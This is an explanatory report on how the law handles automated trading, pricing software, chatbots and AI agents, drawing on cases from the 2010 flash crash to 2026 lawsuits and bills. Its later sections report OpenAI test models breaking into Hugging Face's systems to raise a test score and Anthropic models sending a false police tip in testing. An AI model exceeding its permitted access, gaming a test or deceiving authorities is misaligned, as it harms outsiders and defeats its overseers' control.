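For years, stockbrokers have let software trade and petrol stations have let it set prices without approving each step. This software is much simpler than an AI agent, and some of it only follows fixed instructions. But large sums depended on it, whereas the die-roll studies involved only cents, and regulators have had time to write and enforce rules for it.

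### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. Their staff released final findings on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects these and the earlier findings.

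The staff traced the crash to one large sale. A trader wanted to protect a shareholding by selling 75,000 e-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were raising it by buying the contracts and selling them on to one another within seconds. The algorithm therefore sold faster into a market with few real buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had taken more than five hours over a similar sale earlier that year. The futures exchange's systems paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In the share market, more than 20,000 trades went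 through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The algorithm followed its user's instructions and had no sub-goals of its own. The fault lay in a target that ignored price. The exchange's operator disputed that the sale caused the crash, arguing that it made up only a small part of the day's volume. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing in the same contract on the same day, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Investigators had detailed trading records for that afternoon, far more than most firms keep about their AI agents, yet experts still disagreed about the cause.

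### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a botched software update led it to trade shares that no customer had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes how this happened:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
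2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read these messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. The eighth server then processed 212 customer orders. Without the counter, it kept trading after it had filled them.
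5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

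Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once. Senior staff saw the account filling up on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

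### What the trading rules require

Knight broke the market access rule (rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule covers brokers that connect directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through the connection. Some brokers had let customers' orders reach the exchange unchecked, a practice called "naked access". The rule effectively prohibited this by requiring checks before each trade, according to *Market Access* by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises.

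The European Union's equivalent is a technical standard called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It is more detailed than the US rule.

| Duty | US market access rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before a trade | Block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have abnormal prices or sizes, or look like duplicates | Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages sent to the exchange |
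| Testing | No separate list of tests, but the controls must be "reasonably designed" | Test before first use and before any substantial update, away from the live market |
| Means to stop trading | No explicit "kill switch", though the SEC expects clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Named responsibility | The chief executive certifies each year that the controls comply | A person chosen by senior management authorises each algorithm, and the firm can trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client |
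| Annual review | Review the effectiveness of the controls | Assess and validate the systems, with a report that senior management approves |

RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repeated trades. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle would have limited the damage at Knight because it counts what the software does and works even when nobody has diagnosed the fault. The lender in the debt-collection example could likewise make its agent pause after sending 50 messages with a new tactic until somebody has read a sample.

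### A penalty that did not depend on intent

The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight intended the trades, or even that the trades were unlawful in themselves. Most of the case concerned Knight's controls, which the SEC found had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, the day the rule first applied. Knight had therefore been in breach for more than a year before anything went wrong. The SEC called the violations willful, which in US securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

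This avoids most of the difficulties that AI agents cause for fraud law. If a similar rule covered debt collection, a regulator could ask whether the lender had capped the number of messages, connected the cap to the system that sent them, and tested the agent after each update. The regulator would not need to work out what the agent was trying to do or wait until a customer had lost money.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the system that sent out orders malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in the live market. It changed that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes"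 to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC treated the wording as a separate breach, although it accepted that the error was unintentional.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm. Economic models predict that firms take too little care when they can escape the cost of an accident, but Knight skipped a second check on a software update even though an enormous loss from the failure fell on Knight itself. It seems not to have imagined the failure, and a larger fine might not have changed that. A binding duty to look for such failures did not prevent this one either, because Knight carried out the duty badly and nobody outside the firm noticed in time.

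### Whether the rules reduced disruption

The best evidence on the US rule concerns its effect on ordinary trading. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines the last part of the rule, which took effect in November 2011 and required brokers to check customers' orders against credit and capital limits. The checks slowed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares could then update their prices before faster traders exploited the old ones, and liquidity improved.

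That result weakens the common objection that safety checks make markets work less well. It does not show that the checks prevent crashes, since Knight failed eight months after they took effect. Severe failures are rare, so the effect of even a very effective rule would take many years to appear in the statistics.

An input error at Citigroup in May 2022 gives a rough idea of what order limits can do. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up window containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, so the warnings stopped none of it. UK regulators, who had kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit, found that the bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and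 European share prices briefly fell. The regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

Industry lawyers have criticised how the US rule developed. An article in Law360 (2021) called its first ten years a textbook example of regulation by enforcement, with about $80 million in fines and an informal patchwork of guidance, mostly from self-regulatory bodies. The SEC had avoided detailed requirements so that firms could adapt their controls to their own business. The criticism is fair where brokers could not tell what would count as reasonable, but Knight's failings were clear. The US approach also shows one way to combine binding rules with self-regulation, since the law set the duty and bodies such as FINRA supplied much of the detail.

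### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing software can cause harm that is profitable for the firm and almost invisible, unlike trading failures, which are conspicuous and expensive for the firm. In the laboratory pricing experiments, agents were able to keep prices high without an agreement, and German petrol stations offer a test of this with real customers.

German law requires petrol stations to report their price changes to a public register. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce whether they had bought the software, so the researchers inferred which ones had from changes in each station's pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explained the method in a shorter article with the same main title.

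The researchers counted a station as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to the oil price, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

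Stations that expected higher profits might have been more likely to buy the software, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. If the share was large, the brand's headquarters had probably encouraged or subsidised the software, which would push a station towards adopting for reasons unrelated to its local market. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average.

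The averages combine markets with very different results. A station with no local competitor gained little or nothing from the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors and single adopters among rivals.

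The stations' behaviour supports this reading. In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to answer a price rise. Fast matching leaves little reason to cut prices. Suppose a cut earns a station an extra €20 an hour until its rival matches it. The station gains up to €240 if the rival changes its prices every 12 hours, but less than €2 if the rival's software responds in five minutes.

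The researchers did not observe which stations used the software, and some stations they counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons. The comparison between brands also fails if headquarters introduced something else that raised margins at the same time. The estimates changed between versions. The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reported margin increases of 9% on average and 28% where both of two competing stations adopted the software. The contrast between partial and full adoption appears in both versions and is more reliable than either set of figures. A 40% rise in margin is a much smaller percentage rise in price, since it adds only about 3 cents a litre to a margin of 8 cents.

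### Why competition law struggles with pricing software

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit firms from coordinating through agreements, and the EU rule also covers looser "concerted practices". Neither prohibits a station from watching a competitor's price and responding to it. Like the merchants in the laboratory markets, the stations may have made no agreement.

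Clark and Ershov give two reasons why authorities have looked for communication between firms and not for high prices. First, it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, since costs or demand might explain it. Second, when people collude without communicating, the rule they are following exists only in their heads. They argue that software is different on this second point because its pricing rules are in the code, where an authority could inspect them and forbid those that make collusion likely.

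That works for a program with written rules, but much less well for one that learned its strategy from data, and hardly at all for an agent built on a language model, whose code contains no pricing rule. Clark and Ershov's other suggestion suits agents better. An authority could run the software in simulated markets before firms use it and flag any that punishes a rival's price cuts. They also describe two proposals that Germany's Monopolies Commission made in 2018 for use if evidence of harm emerged. A firm that had broken competition law might have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed, and liability might extend to the outside experts who supplied it.

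### The RealPage cases

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to owners of apartment blocks. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued it, and they later added six property managers as defendants. The Department claims in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, renewals and vacancies, and that the software used it to recommend rents to their competitors. It also claims that the software contained "guardrails" that tended to push recommendations above the competitive level.

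The RealPage case is much easier for competition law than the petrol station case. Each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage, so the government could point to agreements to share data and to use software that aligned prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. In August 2025 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over pricing software used by Las Vegas hotels. It ruled that each hotel's separate licence did not restrain trade. The claimants did not argue on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

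RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. A judge in North Carolina had approved the terms by 19 May 2026, when Dixon (2026) reported the decision in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to rises and falls. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period.

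Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, official settlement site).

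Other claims continue. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge allowed the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. to seek fines and injunctions, but not compensation for residents whose claims the private settlements cover (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In September, a group of states argued in North Carolina that the federal settlement had not ended their claims against RealPage (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

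A settlement proposed the same month matters more for deployers, because Pinnacle, a large property manager, used RealPage's software but did not build it. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle must audit its operations every year and let the government inspect the code of its own pricing product. If it buys another supplier's product, it must obtain a certificate that the product does not use competitors' confidential data, or accept a monitor. Reed and colleagues doubted that deployers could obtain enough information from suppliers by contract, but suppliers have a strong commercial reason to provide a certificate that lets a customer avoid a monitor.

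### City and state laws on pricing algorithms

ProPublica reported that San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis were among the cities that moved to bar landlords from using such software. New York's statewide law took effect in December 2025. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from several owners, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it restricts free speech.

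California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, and it prohibits using or distributing one as part of an illegal agreement or to coerce another firm into adopting a price. It also makes competition claims easier to start, because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

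None of these measures would clearly apply to the German petrol stations. The federal RealPage settlement restricts the use of confidential data, but petrol prices are public. New York's law covers only housing. California's still requires an agreement or coercion, and two stations with separately built software may not share a common algorithm. Merchants whose AI agents run on the same model are a harder case, because a court might treat the model as a common algorithm. Legislators have addressed suppliers that pool competitors' data but have largely not addressed software that learns by itself not to compete.

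### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A share order has a price and a size, so a broker can set limits that a computer can check. Some actions of general-purpose agents are just as measurable. A purchasing agent that places orders or makes payments could follow rules much like the market access rule, with a spending cap, a block on duplicates and a switch that cancels pending transactions. But no numerical limit can distinguish a fair choice of which debtors to pursue from an unfair one.

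Trading also has an established point for checks, because orders reach an exchange through a registered broker who answers to a financial regulator. An office agent sends emails, edits rotas and fills in forms through many different systems, and its work may fall under several regulators or none. Applying a rule that places checks "immediately prior to the submission of orders" to such an agent would require an equivalent point. The closest candidates are payment systems and the interfaces through which agents use other software.

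The firms' incentives differed even more. Knight lost money when its system failed, so a rule that made it look for faults also served its own interests. The petrol stations, however, earned more when their software stopped competing, and the lender's arrears fell. Controls that a firm designs and reviews itself are much better suited to costly mistakes than to profitable misconduct, for which someone outside the firm needs to examine the results. Researchers could examine petrol prices because the law had created a public record of them. That record also let each station's software track its rivals' prices, so a regulator that wants similar data on AI agents may do better to collect it without publishing it.

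Many of the trading rules followed failures. US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares within weeks of the 2010 crash, and RTS 6 arrived almost eight years after it. The market access rule is a partial exception. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the crash, because the danger of unchecked orders was already plain. Regulators could tolerate learning from the later failures because exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 2010 and Knight absorbed most of its own losses. There is no similar way to undo the harm if an agent bullies thousands of debtors or rejects hundreds of job applicants.

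## Court rulings and incidents in which an AI system acted on its own

Securities regulators wrote special rules for automated trading, but most other software falls under laws written with people in mind. When such software causes harm, the firm behind it may argue that it should not be held responsible for something none of its staff chose. That argument has not protected deployers in the best-known cases. Courts have barely begun to consider it for developers. However, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has led to two lawsuits in California and several proposals in Congress.

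### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy ordinary tickets and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims mostly online.

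In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

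The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada did little to defend itself. It gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might argue that a rare error did not breach its duty of care.

The reasoning for holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer should apply more widely. A firm that offers software to its customers invites them to rely on it, and they cannot tell which answers a human has checked. The chatbot only answered a question, whereas the lender's debt-collection agent chose which borrowers to press for payment and how often. But if an airline is responsible for one wrong answer, a lender will struggle to deny responsibility for a campaign of messages sent in its name.

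### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Because the model learned from past cases how much weight to give each input, one could easily argue that no human had decided to discriminate.

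The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in July 2020 that the scoring was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority could have checked that foreign applicants were lawfully resident, as the benefit requires, without using nationality to score risk. In December 2021 the regulator fined the Minister of Finance, who was legally responsible for the processing, €2.75 million. The fine also covered the tax authority's use of nationality to search for organised fraud and its storage of unnecessary records of dual nationality, which it still held for about 1.4 million people in May 2018.

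The test in data protection law is whether the organisation's use of the data was lawful and fair, so the regulator did not have to find an official who wanted to treat foreigners worse. An argument about who made the decision is irrelevant to that test, and here it was also weak on the facts, because people had chosen to give the model nationality as an input.

A harder case would be a model that is never given people's nationality but learns to rely on something correlated with it, such as postcode. The effect would still matter under European law on indirect discrimination, though the organisation could try to justify it.

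The case is less informative about agents that act alone, because the model ranked applications and officials decided whose benefits to stop or reclaim. Harsh repayment rules and human suspicion caused much of the harm in the wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case is also a poor test of whether penalties make private firms more careful, because one part of the state paid the fine to another.

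### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI agent can shop in a user's Amazon account. In November 2025 Amazon sued, arguing that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers without permission and disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction barring the agent from making purchases on Amazon until the case is decided.

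The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent on 4 August 2026. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one who accesses a site through an agent, as Rijo (2026) explained in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

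Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*) and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The decision concerns only the temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial with fuller evidence.

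Air Canada had tried to disclaim responsibility for its own software. Perplexity benefited from a different argument, that its software's actions were part of the user's activity. The court treated the agent much as the law treats any tool, which works well when the agent does what its user asked. But suppose a user asks for the cheapest printer and the agent opens other customers' accounts to look for discount codes. The user did not ask for that and would probably have refused. A court would have to decide whether the user had still "accessed" those accounts, or whether the company that designed the agent was responsible instead.

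Rijo concluded that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a preliminary ruling, and a retailer can still try technical blocks or its contract terms. The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Waiting to restrict a new technology is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma. The risk of waiting here depends on how hard shopping agents will be to restrict once millions of people use them.

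### Who intended the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a better test score. OpenAI both developed and deployed the models, so it cannot point to a separate user as Perplexity did.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the resulting damage, but the access must still be intentional. Victims can sue under the Act in some circumstances, though not for the negligent design of software. California's hacking law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes somebody else to access it.

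The most striking evidence of knowledge is the agents' own written reasoning, some of which described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to a complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A similar note by a human hacker would help a prosecutor prove knowledge. But neither law treats software as a person who can commit the offence, and companies ordinarily acquire knowledge through their employees, not their programs.

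OpenAI's staff seem to have intended to measure hacking skill inside a closed test, not to break into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

A claimant could try to prove wilful blindness instead. The US Supreme Court set a demanding test for this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so poor monitoring is not enough.

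The complaint alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses on public models. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The break-in followed on 10 and 11 July. The staff's conduct looks reckless if they expected the agents to get out again, but careless at worst if they thought they had fixed the problem. In either case, they did not necessarily intend an attack on anyone.

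Some US courts combine what several employees knew and attribute the total to the company, but that helps only if the pieces together amount to knowledge of the break-in. On the facts made public so far, it is quite possible that nobody had the intent that federal hacking law requires. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned more generally that an agent might do something that a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

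Weil's warning fits criminal law best, because civil claims for negligence, defective products or unfair business practices don't all require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that such claims might hold companies accountable, though he expected confusing case law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

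### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It argues that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming the machine. Even without that defence available to OpenAI, LASST must still prove the knowledge that the hacking law requires.

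LASST was not hacked, so it also has to show an injury of its own. It points to dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other projects to brief officials and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance of succeeding. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. Businesses that depend on AI developers may have good reasons not to sue one, so a rule that only the direct victim can enforce may go unenforced.

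LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages. Part of the requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. If the next break-in also happened without any employee's knowledge, OpenAI could argue that it had not breached that part. LASST's broader claim, which does not depend on hacking law, is that a company acts unfairly when it makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

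California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

This approach largely avoids the question of who intended the break-in, because the alleged knowledge concerns the test conditions, which people at OpenAI chose. The approach resembles the Knight Capital case, where the SEC penalised inadequate controls and did not need to prove that anyone had wanted the trades. But nuisance law can still require proof of knowledge. When a Californian appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for lead in homes in 2017, it required proof that they had known of the hazard when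 they promoted the paint.

The state says that the attack was foreseeable. Its best evidence may be OpenAI's admission, reported by Stanciuc, that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. But an incident helps to show that the attack was foreseeable only if OpenAI knew about it before July. Any incidents it discovered during a later investigation would not have given it that warning.

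Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI only $200,000, a trivial sum for the company, but the total could be enormous if the court counted each user the company had misled as a violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it is a poor defence, because if every laboratory knew of the danger, OpenAI could more easily have foreseen it.

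### The response in Washington

House members were the first to react, and by 23 July they had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). With this power, the government could limit a continuing danger without proving anyone's intent. It would not have stopped the July break-in unless officials had known about it, and even OpenAI did not know.

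The Senate hearing on 30 September dealt more directly with liability. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill he is sponsoring with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

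*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill in more detail and suggests that the test for developers is easier to meet than recklessness. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

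That test would have suited the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it would have struggled to deny knowing that they might be able to hack. The dispute would have been over whether its safeguards were reasonable. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has spoken of prison for executives. Criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness unless it is extreme, so Congress may have to limit the lower standard to civil cases. A new offence could not apply to the July break-in anyway, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

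Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. On 1 October, Roll Call described it as forthcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had already introduced it. A day later, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, also described it as forthcoming.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in early October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce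 Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

| Rule | What a prosecutor or claimant would have to prove | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Somebody intentionally entered a computer without authorisation | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, for users | Reckless deployment of an agent that hacked | Announced; reports differ on whether introduced |
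| AI Agent Accountability Act, for developers | The developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced; reports differ on whether introduced |
| CLAIM Act | The developer's AI caused the harm, however careful the developer was | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | The system's design was defective or unreasonably dangerous, or the developer failed to warn or broke a warranty | Introduced, September 2025 |

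The Trump administration would rather use existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump has suggested the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. Eastland also found legal experts who doubted that existing law was strong enough, because few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes wrong or how careful a developer has to be. Bessent's principle is close to the CLAIM Act, but it does not describe a federal hacking statute that requires intent and excludes claims for negligent design.

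On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

It had apparently changed its approach by mid-November. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software vendor Emergent, reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly feared that the threat of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information. The evidence is thin because it rests on a vendor's account of a closed meeting. The agencies would also still have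 to act on the advice.

The idea resembles the penalty waivers for pilots who report their own mistakes. It would protect developers much less, because advice to federal agencies cannot stop states or private claimants from suing. California sued OpenAI within days. A developer's lawyers would surely notice that a voluntary report to the federal government could become evidence in a California court.

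### Strict liability for developers

The CLAIM Act revives an old argument about whether developers should pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid. The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI development to blasting and storing explosives, "abnormally dangerous" activities for which US courts already impose strict liability. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts generally ask whether it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon.

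Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. Chatbots are in common use, but testing an agent's hacking skills with its usual safeguards switched off is not. Stolen data is not physical harm, so courts would probably need a new statute to apply the doctrine to a case like Hugging Face. Ohm stays closer to the existing doctrine by proposing strict liability where agents cause serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

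The economic argument for strict liability is that it discourages activities that are expected to do more harm than good even when carried out carefully. Suppose a series of tests is worth $2 million to a developer but carries an expected $3 million of harm to outsiders even after every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing, so it runs the tests. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $1 million, so it redesigns the tests or gives them up. Victims would also not have to argue over what counts as reasonable care in a field whose standards change every few months.

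Opponents reply that developers often do not control how people use their models. Under a light-touch federal framework summarised by The Fulcrum, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. Several Republicans at the Senate hearing worried about falling behind China, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if the United States did. But strict liability does not require a pause, because a company that pays for the damage can continue if the work is still worthwhile.

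The objection about control is much stronger. If the developer had to pay for everything, the lender in the debt-collection example would have less reason to withhold the medical notes or read the messages. Joint liability would give both the developer and the lender some reason to prevent harm. A product liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to another business.

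Product liability traditionally applies to products that somebody sells or supplies, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested internally. A bill that treats AI systems as products could therefore cover a faulty chatbot but not the break-in that revived the debate, unless the bill also addressed unreleased models.

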